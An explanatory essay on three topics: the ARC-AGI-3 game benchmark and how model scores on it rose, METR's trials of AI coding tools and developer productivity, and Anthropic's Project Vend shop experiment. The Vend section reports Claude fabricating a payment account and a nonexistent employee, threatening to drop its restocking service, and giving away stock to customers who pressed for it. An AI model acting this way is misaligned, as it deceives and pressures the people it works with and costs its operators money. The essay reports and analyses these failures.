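The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and a language model receives this grid as text. On each turn the player presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move, and nothing happens between turns. In cd82, for example, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a target, while tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games have codes for names because a descriptive title could give away the goal.

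The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation also ran a million random moves through each game to check that nobody could get past the tutorial by luck. The foundation divided the 135 games as it had the grid tasks, into 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so that practice on the public set would help less than it had with the grids. (The foundation's current testing policy, published by ARC Prize, describes the public games as the harder ones.)

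### Scoring by the number of moves

For each level a model completes, its score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the human baseline for the number of actions and a is the number the model used. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so a game with n levels scores

E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

up to a ceiling set by the weighted share of levels completed. The overall result is the average across games.

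The paper gives the example of a level that takes a person ten actions and a model 100. The model's efficiency is 0.1, and squaring it gives a score of 1 percent. In practice the model would score zero, because the official test stops it after five times the human number of actions. The lowest possible score for completing a level is therefore (1/5)², or 4 percent.

A model that beats all five levels of a game but takes three times as many actions as people do scores 1/9, or 11 percent. A model that plays the first two levels as efficiently as a person but can't get any further scores 20 percent, because those levels carry 3/15 of the weight. The second model scores higher even though only the first worked out how to beat every level.

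Claude Opus 4.7 beat the first level of the seven-level game ka59 in 37 actions and got no further. It scored 2.04 percent, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. Even perfect play on that level would have earned only 1/28 of the available credit, or 3.6 percent.

A forum user, momom2, objected in *momom2's shortform* that there is no good reason for the formula to punish slow play quadratically, and that it is most informative only near human performance. The foundation squared the measure because a model needing twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half credit, which the foundation considered too generous. Very low scores are hard to interpret. A model would score 0.27 percent overall if it beat the first level of every five-level game using five times the human number of actions, or if it played the first level perfectly in one game out of 25 and failed everything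 else.

### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a San Francisco testing center. About ten people tried each game. As with the grids, the foundation kept a game only if at least two people solved it. Solving a game meant finishing every level on the first attempt. Half of all attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes.

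ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), states, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human score is 100% because of how the benchmark is designed, as it was for ARC-AGI-2, while the AI score is an efficiency score for individual models.

Attempt counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* give a better idea of how a typical person did. People finished 145 of 342 attempts on the public games, or 42 percent. All ten players beat the game r11l, but only two of 14 beat bp35. OpenAI estimated from the same logs that the average tester would score 48 percent under the official formula. The gap between people and AI models at launch was therefore still large, but closer to 48 points than to 100.

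The baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed the level, so it describes a typical successful player and excludes people who failed. The foundation first used the second-best player, but changed this after finding a level in which one unlucky early choice could make that player's score impossible to match. It said the change, together with a higher cap on level scores, raised results for people and models by about half a percentage point.

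### From under 1 percent to 100

The launch scores below come from the paper, and the May scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The June score is from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Both scores for Astra, a version of GPT-6, are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The rest are from ARC Prize's running results table, which doesn't list the harness. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 used the provider's harness.

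| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% | standard |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | standard |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% | standard |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | standard |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | standard |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | standard |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | standard |
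| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | provider's |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | not stated |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | provider's |

Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two at the top mean little. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 beat five public games that no model had beaten, and that the foundation had time to test it at only one reasoning setting.

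Smaller models still do badly. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 percent in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55 percent in November. Like GPT-5.6, Inkling had done far better on the ARC-AGI-2 grids, scoring 81.7 percent.

### Why the May models failed

The foundation analyzed 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Software agents compared each record with a written strategy for the game, and a person then checked the findings. Most often, the models correctly identified what an action did but didn't turn it into a usable rule. In cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two, and it scored zero.

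Both models also misidentified the games as familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout. A lucky win could hurt later play just as much. In ka59, Opus wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character, and acting on this happened to beat the first level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but Opus kept using the same theory and never recovered.

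This is close to what skeptics mean by pattern matching, and it is better evidence for their view than the scores are, because it shows a familiar pattern crowding out what was on the screen. But ARC Prize also found that the two models failed differently. Opus committed itself to wrong theories. GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then wandered off, for example by spotting the mirror effect in ar25 and going on to consider Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. (GPT-5.5 doesn't normally reveal its reasoning, so these observations come from a separate run in which the foundation prompted it to describe its thinking.)

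### Playing without a memory

Two months later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed some of the wandering to the official harness, which it said discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

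A screen has 4,096 cells, so under that limit the record can hold at most 42 screens, even at one character per cell. People take about 50 actions to complete the sixth level of the game vc33. A model playing just as well would no longer have the level's first screens in its record by the time it finished.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with the harness, but the foundation's tests of GPT-6 later also found a large effect.

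The discovery suggests a possible explanation for some of the failures. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes the foundation's observation that GPT-5.6 almost always worked out a game's main mechanics but couldn't combine them into a plan. A player who forgot the plan after every move would fail in the same way. Forgetting might also explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had answered. It can't explain Opus 4.7's trouble with ka59, because Opus remembered its mistaken theory.

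### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

Under the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. GPT-6 Astra wrote them in its own dense shorthand. In one game, the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" set out an ordered plan for two colored mechanisms. Other notes matched each control to the cell that operated it, or recorded the player's position and direction. ARC Prize had seen other models take such notes, but found Astra's unusually precise. In May the models had identified what a key did but then failed to use that information, whereas Astra wrote the effect down as a rule and planned with it.

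With the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Counting moves favors a player that thinks a lot before acting, because only actions that affect the game count. A model can try out a long series of moves in its reasoning without lowering its score. But the reasoning costs money. The 99.9 percent run came to $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. On that comparison, Astra was about 27 times as expensive as a person.

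### Memory and learning

The foundation ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The other, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own tools for managing context. For OpenAI, these are the two settings it had recommended in July.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
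|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning helped Astra a great deal when it had to manage its own notes, and hardly at all when it didn't. The oddest result is that it scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning, twice its score at low effort. This may be because a model with reasoning turned off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. The provider's harness still added 61 points with reasoning off, when there should have been little private thinking for it to preserve. If there was little, a usable record of what had happened in the game mattered at least as much as the earlier thinking.

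TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cited the same row, because Astra with no reasoning in one harness beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the other. The article also pointed out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6, used results from two different tests. That correction is fair, but the headline goes too far. With the standard harness for both models, Astra still scored 62.7 percent against GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 had the same two memory settings and reached only 38.3 percent on the public games.

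To learn a game, a player has to work out the rules from experience and apply them on later levels. That takes memory, but a player with a perfect record of the game will still lose if it draws the wrong rule from it. The 37-point gap between Astra's best scores with the two harnesses comes mostly from having to decide for itself what to write down, not from a difference in its ability to work out rules, since the model was the same in both cases. Neither harness changes the network, so the model learns only within a single game and keeps none of that learning for the next one.

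### Do scores with a harness count?

The ARC Prize Foundation at first refused to count scores that models achieved with harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that people play the games without coaching or tools, and that a harness can contain much of its designer's intelligence. To demonstrate this, the foundation built a harness that replayed human solutions. It also cited a harness by researchers at Duke University that let the model search its history with code. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at zero on bp35. The foundation concluded that such gains don't carry over to games the designers hadn't seen.

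The example doesn't quite support that. The researchers had built their harness around three other games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), so tr87 and bp35 were new to them. The harness worked on one unseen game and failed on the other, which is evidence that it transfers unevenly.

It also means that a model could score zero at launch on a game it was able to play. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where teams report their own results, the Duke team has an entry of 50.2 percent on the public games, dated before the official launch. By the end of July, three other systems on the leaderboard had reached 99 percent or more. Most of the successful systems had the model write and test a program that simulated the game, which is much more help than memory. A general-purpose harness with memory and code execution, which the foundation adapted for the games in May, scored only 5.2 percent.

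Momom2 thought that banning harnesses was like banning written reasoning on the first ARC test. The foundation half agreed, predicting in its paper that the best general ideas would move from outside harnesses into the models' own services, as written reasoning had. Compaction is one such idea. After OpenAI's complaint, Chollet said that harnesses built for the benchmark were still not allowed but that general settings available to every customer were fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted that companies' scores could become less comparable, provided the settings and costs were clear. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

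The provider's score better measures whether a system from the current paradigm can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. Its settings weren't made for these games, ordinary products use them, and the human players also kept their memories. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should pass with the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, well below the baseline but above OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

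The scoring formula and the loss of memory made the launch scores understate what models could do, but the models of spring 2026 were still poor at these games without special help. Even if the two settings had tripled GPT-5.5's score as well, it would have reached only about 1.3 percent. But the broader claim that models of this kind couldn't learn unfamiliar games efficiently failed in just over five months.

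### What a perfect score leaves open

Developers may have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. Anthropic didn't explain the jump to 30 percent, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests targeted training data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. The private games were meant to limit the benefit of such training, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of it they did.

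As with the grids, the offline competition is a partial check on whether the games had leaked. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56 percent, using an open system built for these games. The same lab had won a small preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58 percent, using a network that learned which actions would change the screen.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but doesn't claim the model is AGI. It said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it describes the games as closed and deterministic. Each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. That makes learning easier, because a model can learn what a key does from one try and safely base a long plan on it. Many real tasks don't allow this, because their goals are debatable and other people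 change the situation during the work.

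## The trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools sped up real work on large open-source programs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, July 2025) reported that 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer on their own tasks when they could use AI. The developers believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. The result is weak evidence about whether models reason, but it bears directly on whether AI tools are as useful as their users think.

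### How the trial worked

The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split big ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether to allow AI for that task. One task was to fix a sentence-splitting tool that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer predicted that it would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned to the group without AI, and the developer finished it in 24 minutes.

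When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. The developers, whom METR paid $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked on each task, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. Of the 246 tasks they finished, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not.

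### From completion times to 19 percent

Comparing average times would give a slowdown of 34 percent. But by chance the tasks with AI were somewhat harder. The developers had predicted that those would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted an equation that takes the prediction into account:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time the task took, F is the developer's prediction of the time without AI, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. Fitting the equation to all 246 tasks gives the constants α, β and δ, and ε is whatever remains unexplained for each task. Since the equation uses logarithms, β describes a ratio of times, and the change due to AI is

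S = e^β − 1

The estimated 19 percent increase in time corresponds to a β of about 0.174. The 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from a 2 to a 39 percent increase, which implies a standard error of about 0.079 for β.

Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike on average in everything settled beforehand, including difficulties that nobody wrote down. The tasks were also listed before they were assigned, so a developer couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into several. But random assignment doesn't control what happens afterwards. The developers knew which tasks allowed AI, chose the order in which to do them, and could be more thorough on some than on others. Random assignment also doesn't make 16 volunteers representative of programmers in general.

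The confidence interval doesn't account for that last problem either. By default it treats the 246 tasks as independent, although they came from only 16 people. In a revised version of the paper, Becker and colleagues tried several ways of allowing for this. Most made little difference, but one that resampled developers as well as tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. The default interval's lower end was 2 percent, so it wouldn't have to widen much to include no effect.

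### Why the tools may have cost time

Screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for the model and checking its output. They were also idle slightly more often.

In its revised paper, METR considers 21 possible causes of the slowdown and finds evidence for five: developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the maintainers' unwritten knowledge. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's code changes, and all of them said they had to modify AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing it by hand. Another said that a particular line had to stay because of an old compatibility problem, and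 that the model had no access to that information.

An invented calculation shows how unreliability and expertise combine. Suppose that trying AI on a piece of code takes 15 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking, and that the result is usable 44 percent of the time. An expert who could write the code in 30 minutes needs on average

15 + 0.56 × 30 ≈ 32 minutes

and so loses a little time by trying. A newcomer who would need an hour takes about 49 minutes on average and saves almost a fifth. The tool is exactly as good in both cases.

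METR found a larger slowdown on tasks where developers rated themselves highly experienced, though it calls this only moderate evidence. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes) thought AI had saved three hours. So METR largely agrees with the complaint that such large, familiar code bases are unusual, and writes that its results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

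Inexperience with the tools is a weaker objection to the results. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the rest, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. METR had also trained everyone in the basics. In the first version of the paper, the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25 percent faster with AI. A second developer then told METR that they had misreported their past experience, which was over 100 hours. With both developers included, the speedup fell to roughly zero, though two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

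The trial's weakest point is its sample of only 16 developers. Three quarters of them were slower with AI, so the average doesn't depend on one or two people, and other ways of analyzing the data gave similar results. But reanalyzing the same data can't show how a different group of developers would have done.

METR also checked for several less obvious distortions:

| Suspicion | What METR found |
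|---|---|
| Developers ignored the rules or didn't use AI | AI in 3 of 54 recordings where METR had forbidden it; no AI in 16.4% of 44 recordings where METR had allowed it |
| An unfamiliar editor slowed them down | 24% slowdown among those with comparable editors for both kinds of task |
| They abandoned hard tasks in one group | 21% slowdown among those who abandoned none |
| They misreported their time | 25% slowdown by length of recording, 24% by self-report on the same tasks |
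| Missing review times skewed the result | 14% to 23% slowdown under extreme assumptions |

When developers break the rules or leave AI unused, the two groups become more alike, which would tend to hide an effect of AI rather than create one. Old models don't explain the slowdown either. The engineer Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised METR for using state-of-the-art tools when many studies relied on older ones.

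The trial was fair evidence about early-2025 tools used by developers who hardly needed help. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI doesn't speed up most developers, or that it wouldn't soon speed up these ones. They had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by themselves but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. That supports the skeptics' complaint about reliability but is weak evidence of a permanent limit, since a better model could fix faults like missing tests and documentation.

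### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved 20 percent. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, that means they expected to need 76 minutes, thought they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, whose predictions were even less accurate. On average, the economists predicted a saving of 39 percent and the machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

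In a later note on how it communicates research, METR writes that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust takeaway than "AI slows down developers". The confidence interval supports this, since even at its favorable end tasks took 2 percent longer, 22 percentage points away from what the developers believed. METR's researchers also expected the gap in perception to carry over to other settings better than the slowdown.

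The researchers considered making the gap their headline but decided against it. They trusted their measurement, and because many of them believed that AI was advancing quickly, playing down a contrary result would have risked biasing the report toward their own views.

The developers could tell which tasks suited AI better, but they greatly overestimated the overall benefit. The slowdown shrank steadily as the time saving they had predicted for a task grew, and AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had predicted savings of a third or more. They may also have valued something other than speed. After the trial, 69 percent kept using Cursor, and one said that working with AI "felt like less effort".

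### A second study with a different answer

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Fifty-seven developers, ten of them from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The new participants' projects were more varied, and some were smaller and less mature.

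| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Posts soon claimed that METR had found an 18 percent productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that METR had not claimed this. The 18 percent comes from only ten people, and both new intervals include zero. Weighting the two groups' estimates by their precision gives a combined time saving of about 6 percent, with an interval from roughly 16 percent less time to 5 percent more.

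The change since the first trial, from 19 percent longer to 18 percent shorter, is harder to attribute to chance. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance only about one time in 40. But the comparison is imperfect because the ten developers who returned were not a random sample of the original 16.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this mainly on conversations with participants. It calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The main problem is a selection effect, meaning that the people and tasks in the study differed systematically from those left out. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some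 tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. That probably made people less willing to give up AI, so some of the refusals may be due to the lower pay rather than better tools.

### How withheld tasks hide a saving

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, seven would take 95 minutes each and three would take 40 minutes each. Using AI for all ten would reduce the total from 1,000 minutes to 785, or by 21.5 percent.

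The developer can't face doing the last three tasks by hand and doesn't submit them. METR randomizes the other seven and measures a saving of 5 percent. The randomization works, so 5 percent is right for those seven tasks, but not for the developer's work as a whole.

If a second developer has the same ten tasks and submits them all, the trial covers 17 tasks. They would take 1,700 minutes without AI and 1,450 with it, so the measured saving rises to about 15 percent. METR believes withholding affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so the bias could be large for an individual developer but moderate for the whole trial.

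Developers in the first trial were right about which tasks suited AI better, so the tasks that developers withheld probably included some of the largest savings. Those savings may still have been smaller than the developers imagined. They withheld the tasks because they *expected* AI to help, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong, so a skeptic could reasonably object to taking the reported savings at face value.

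Unfinished tasks probably biased the result in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when METR didn't allow AI for it, and one completed none of those tasks. If they skipped the slowest ones, the completed tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

It is harder to tell whether other distortions raised or lowered the estimated speedup. Agents had led some developers to choose tasks that AI does well, so the submitted tasks may have suited AI better than the developers' older work did. Some also said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long either one took. METR still thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. The withheld tasks do seem to make the estimates too low, but the effects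 of the other problems are too uncertain to call the estimates a lower bound.

No simple design change would solve all of the trial's problems. If METR gave everyone the same tasks, developers couldn't hold any back, but the tasks would no longer be their own. If it assigned each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, this would reduce selection among tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay.

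### Other experiments with programmers

Earlier experiments mostly found that AI helped. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes one by Peng and colleagues, in which developers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, wrote a small JavaScript web server 55.8 percent faster than a control group. Becker and colleagues objected that few programmers do work like this, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers.

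The trials by Cui and colleagues are much closer to ordinary work. They covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company, and access to Copilot raised output by an average of 26 percent. If the tasks stayed the same size, each took about 21 percent less time. Junior developers accounted for most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code base gained little or nothing measurable. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gives smaller figures by company for a related paper by Cui and colleagues. Weekly pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) rose by 12.9 to 21.8 percent at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7 percent at Accenture.

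METR's researchers distrust such counts because a developer with AI might write wordier code or split the same work into more pull requests. This weakness doesn't make METR's trial the better guide to programming in general. Cui and colleagues studied about 300 times as many developers, and their finding about senior staff fits METR's result quite well. In the earlier experiments, researchers measured larger gains with weaker AI, mostly models no more capable than GPT-4, so the explanation must lie mainly in the people, the tasks and the way output was measured.

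Even field experiments with random assignment have produced mixed results. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), some found no significant change in merged pull requests and others found a significant increase. Results are hard to compare partly because researchers don't agree on what productivity is. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a research review by Wittig and Mailach (2026), counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts, while a typical study used only five.

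A company doesn't necessarily finish more software when its programmers write code faster. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI assistants and agents at different times, comparing changes in work at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that hadn't yet. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Because the firms chose when to adopt the tools, this design is weaker than a randomized trial, but it covers far more of the production process. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study with a similar result. Developers with AI wrote much more code, but their releases of new software didn't increase as much.

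This also exposes a gap in METR's first trial. METR counted the time developers spent answering reviewers' comments, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It didn't count the reviewers' own time, so a tool that moved work from the developer to the reviewer would have looked better than it was.

### Measurements from 2026

As developers become less willing to work without AI, METR has looked for ways to measure AI's effect without a control group. In February, METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output, and METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member actually spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

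METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people use AI where they expect it to work and some of the tasks wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, about three and a half were work the person wouldn't have done without AI. Time spent on other work also lowers the overall gain. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings has done 16 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a speedup of 2.5. The staff member with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average. METR's trials, which accounted for time one task at a time, were poorly suited to measuring that way of working.

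Between February and April, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. A researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week has gained a lot of speed but perhaps not much value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported value was 1.4 to 2 times as high as without it, depending on how the question was worded.

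These answers warrant the same caution as the developers' guesses in 2025. Respondents looking back to March 2025 estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without it. METR was measuring a slowdown in its trial that same season. The survey covered different people doing different work, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the contrast is a reason to discount the later figures as well. METR's staff, who knew the earlier results, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the value.

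The largest recent claim concerns Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, METR (2026) asked what this would mean for a researcher's total output. One of its models, a standard one in economics called Cobb-Douglas, multiplies coding by other work, each raised to the power of its share of working time. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI and the rest of their work stayed the same, eight times as much code would raise their output by a factor of

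8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

All of METR's models put the gain above a factor of two. But they assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, an assumption METR designed its first trial to avoid. In that trial, developers with AI wrote 47 percent more code relative to the predicted length of their tasks (a difference that could have been chance) and took longer to finish. An eightfold increase in lines of code could include a lot of padding and still reflect a real gain, so a slowdown at Anthropic in 2026 looks very unlikely, though the line count can't show how much of the gain is real.

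## AI agents that ran businesses at a loss

In METR's trials, a programmer could throw away bad code before it did harm. An agent running a shop sets prices, orders stock and bargains with customers for weeks, often without anyone checking its decisions first, so its mistakes cost money. That makes running a shop a good test of Marcus's claim that agents are too unreliable to be useful. The results are also easier to interpret than those of a failed deployment at a company, where staff may hardly have used the tool.

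### A month in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. (The published version leaves the starting balance blank.)

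The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the company's Slack. It could search the web and send email. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

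The shop lost money, and its steepest loss came from metal cubes. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others followed, Claudius quoted prices without researching them, then bought a large batch to sell for less than it had paid. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and gave away items including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Employees got a 25 percent discount, which requires marking an item up by a third just to recover its cost, and they made up 99 percent of the customers. When someone questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

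Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on inadequate tools and instructions. This explains the below-cost sales and the return of the discounts reasonably well, since Claudius had poor records of its customers and its own decisions. Anthropic also speculated that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to give customers what they asked for, which is the more natural explanation for the free cube.

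Other mistakes look like bad judgment. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Claudius didn't need better tools to see the profit, and an agent eager to please would have said yes. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where employees could get it free, even after a customer pointed this out.

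Claudius also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that didn't exist. On March 31 it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and red tie. After employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, then settled on the explanation that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off or how Claudius recovered. Parts of the setup were deceptive, including the email system, but that doesn't explain why Claudius said it would wear a blazer.

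Customers made the job harder for Claudius by trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. A human shopkeeper might also have lost money at first. Nobody ran the same shop with a person in charge, so the trial can't show how large the gap between Claudius and a human was, though most people would have stopped the discounts sooner.

### New models, new tools and a manager

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, covers a much more successful period. Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item. Weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. But Anthropic admitted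 that Claudius still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable in spite of its manager.

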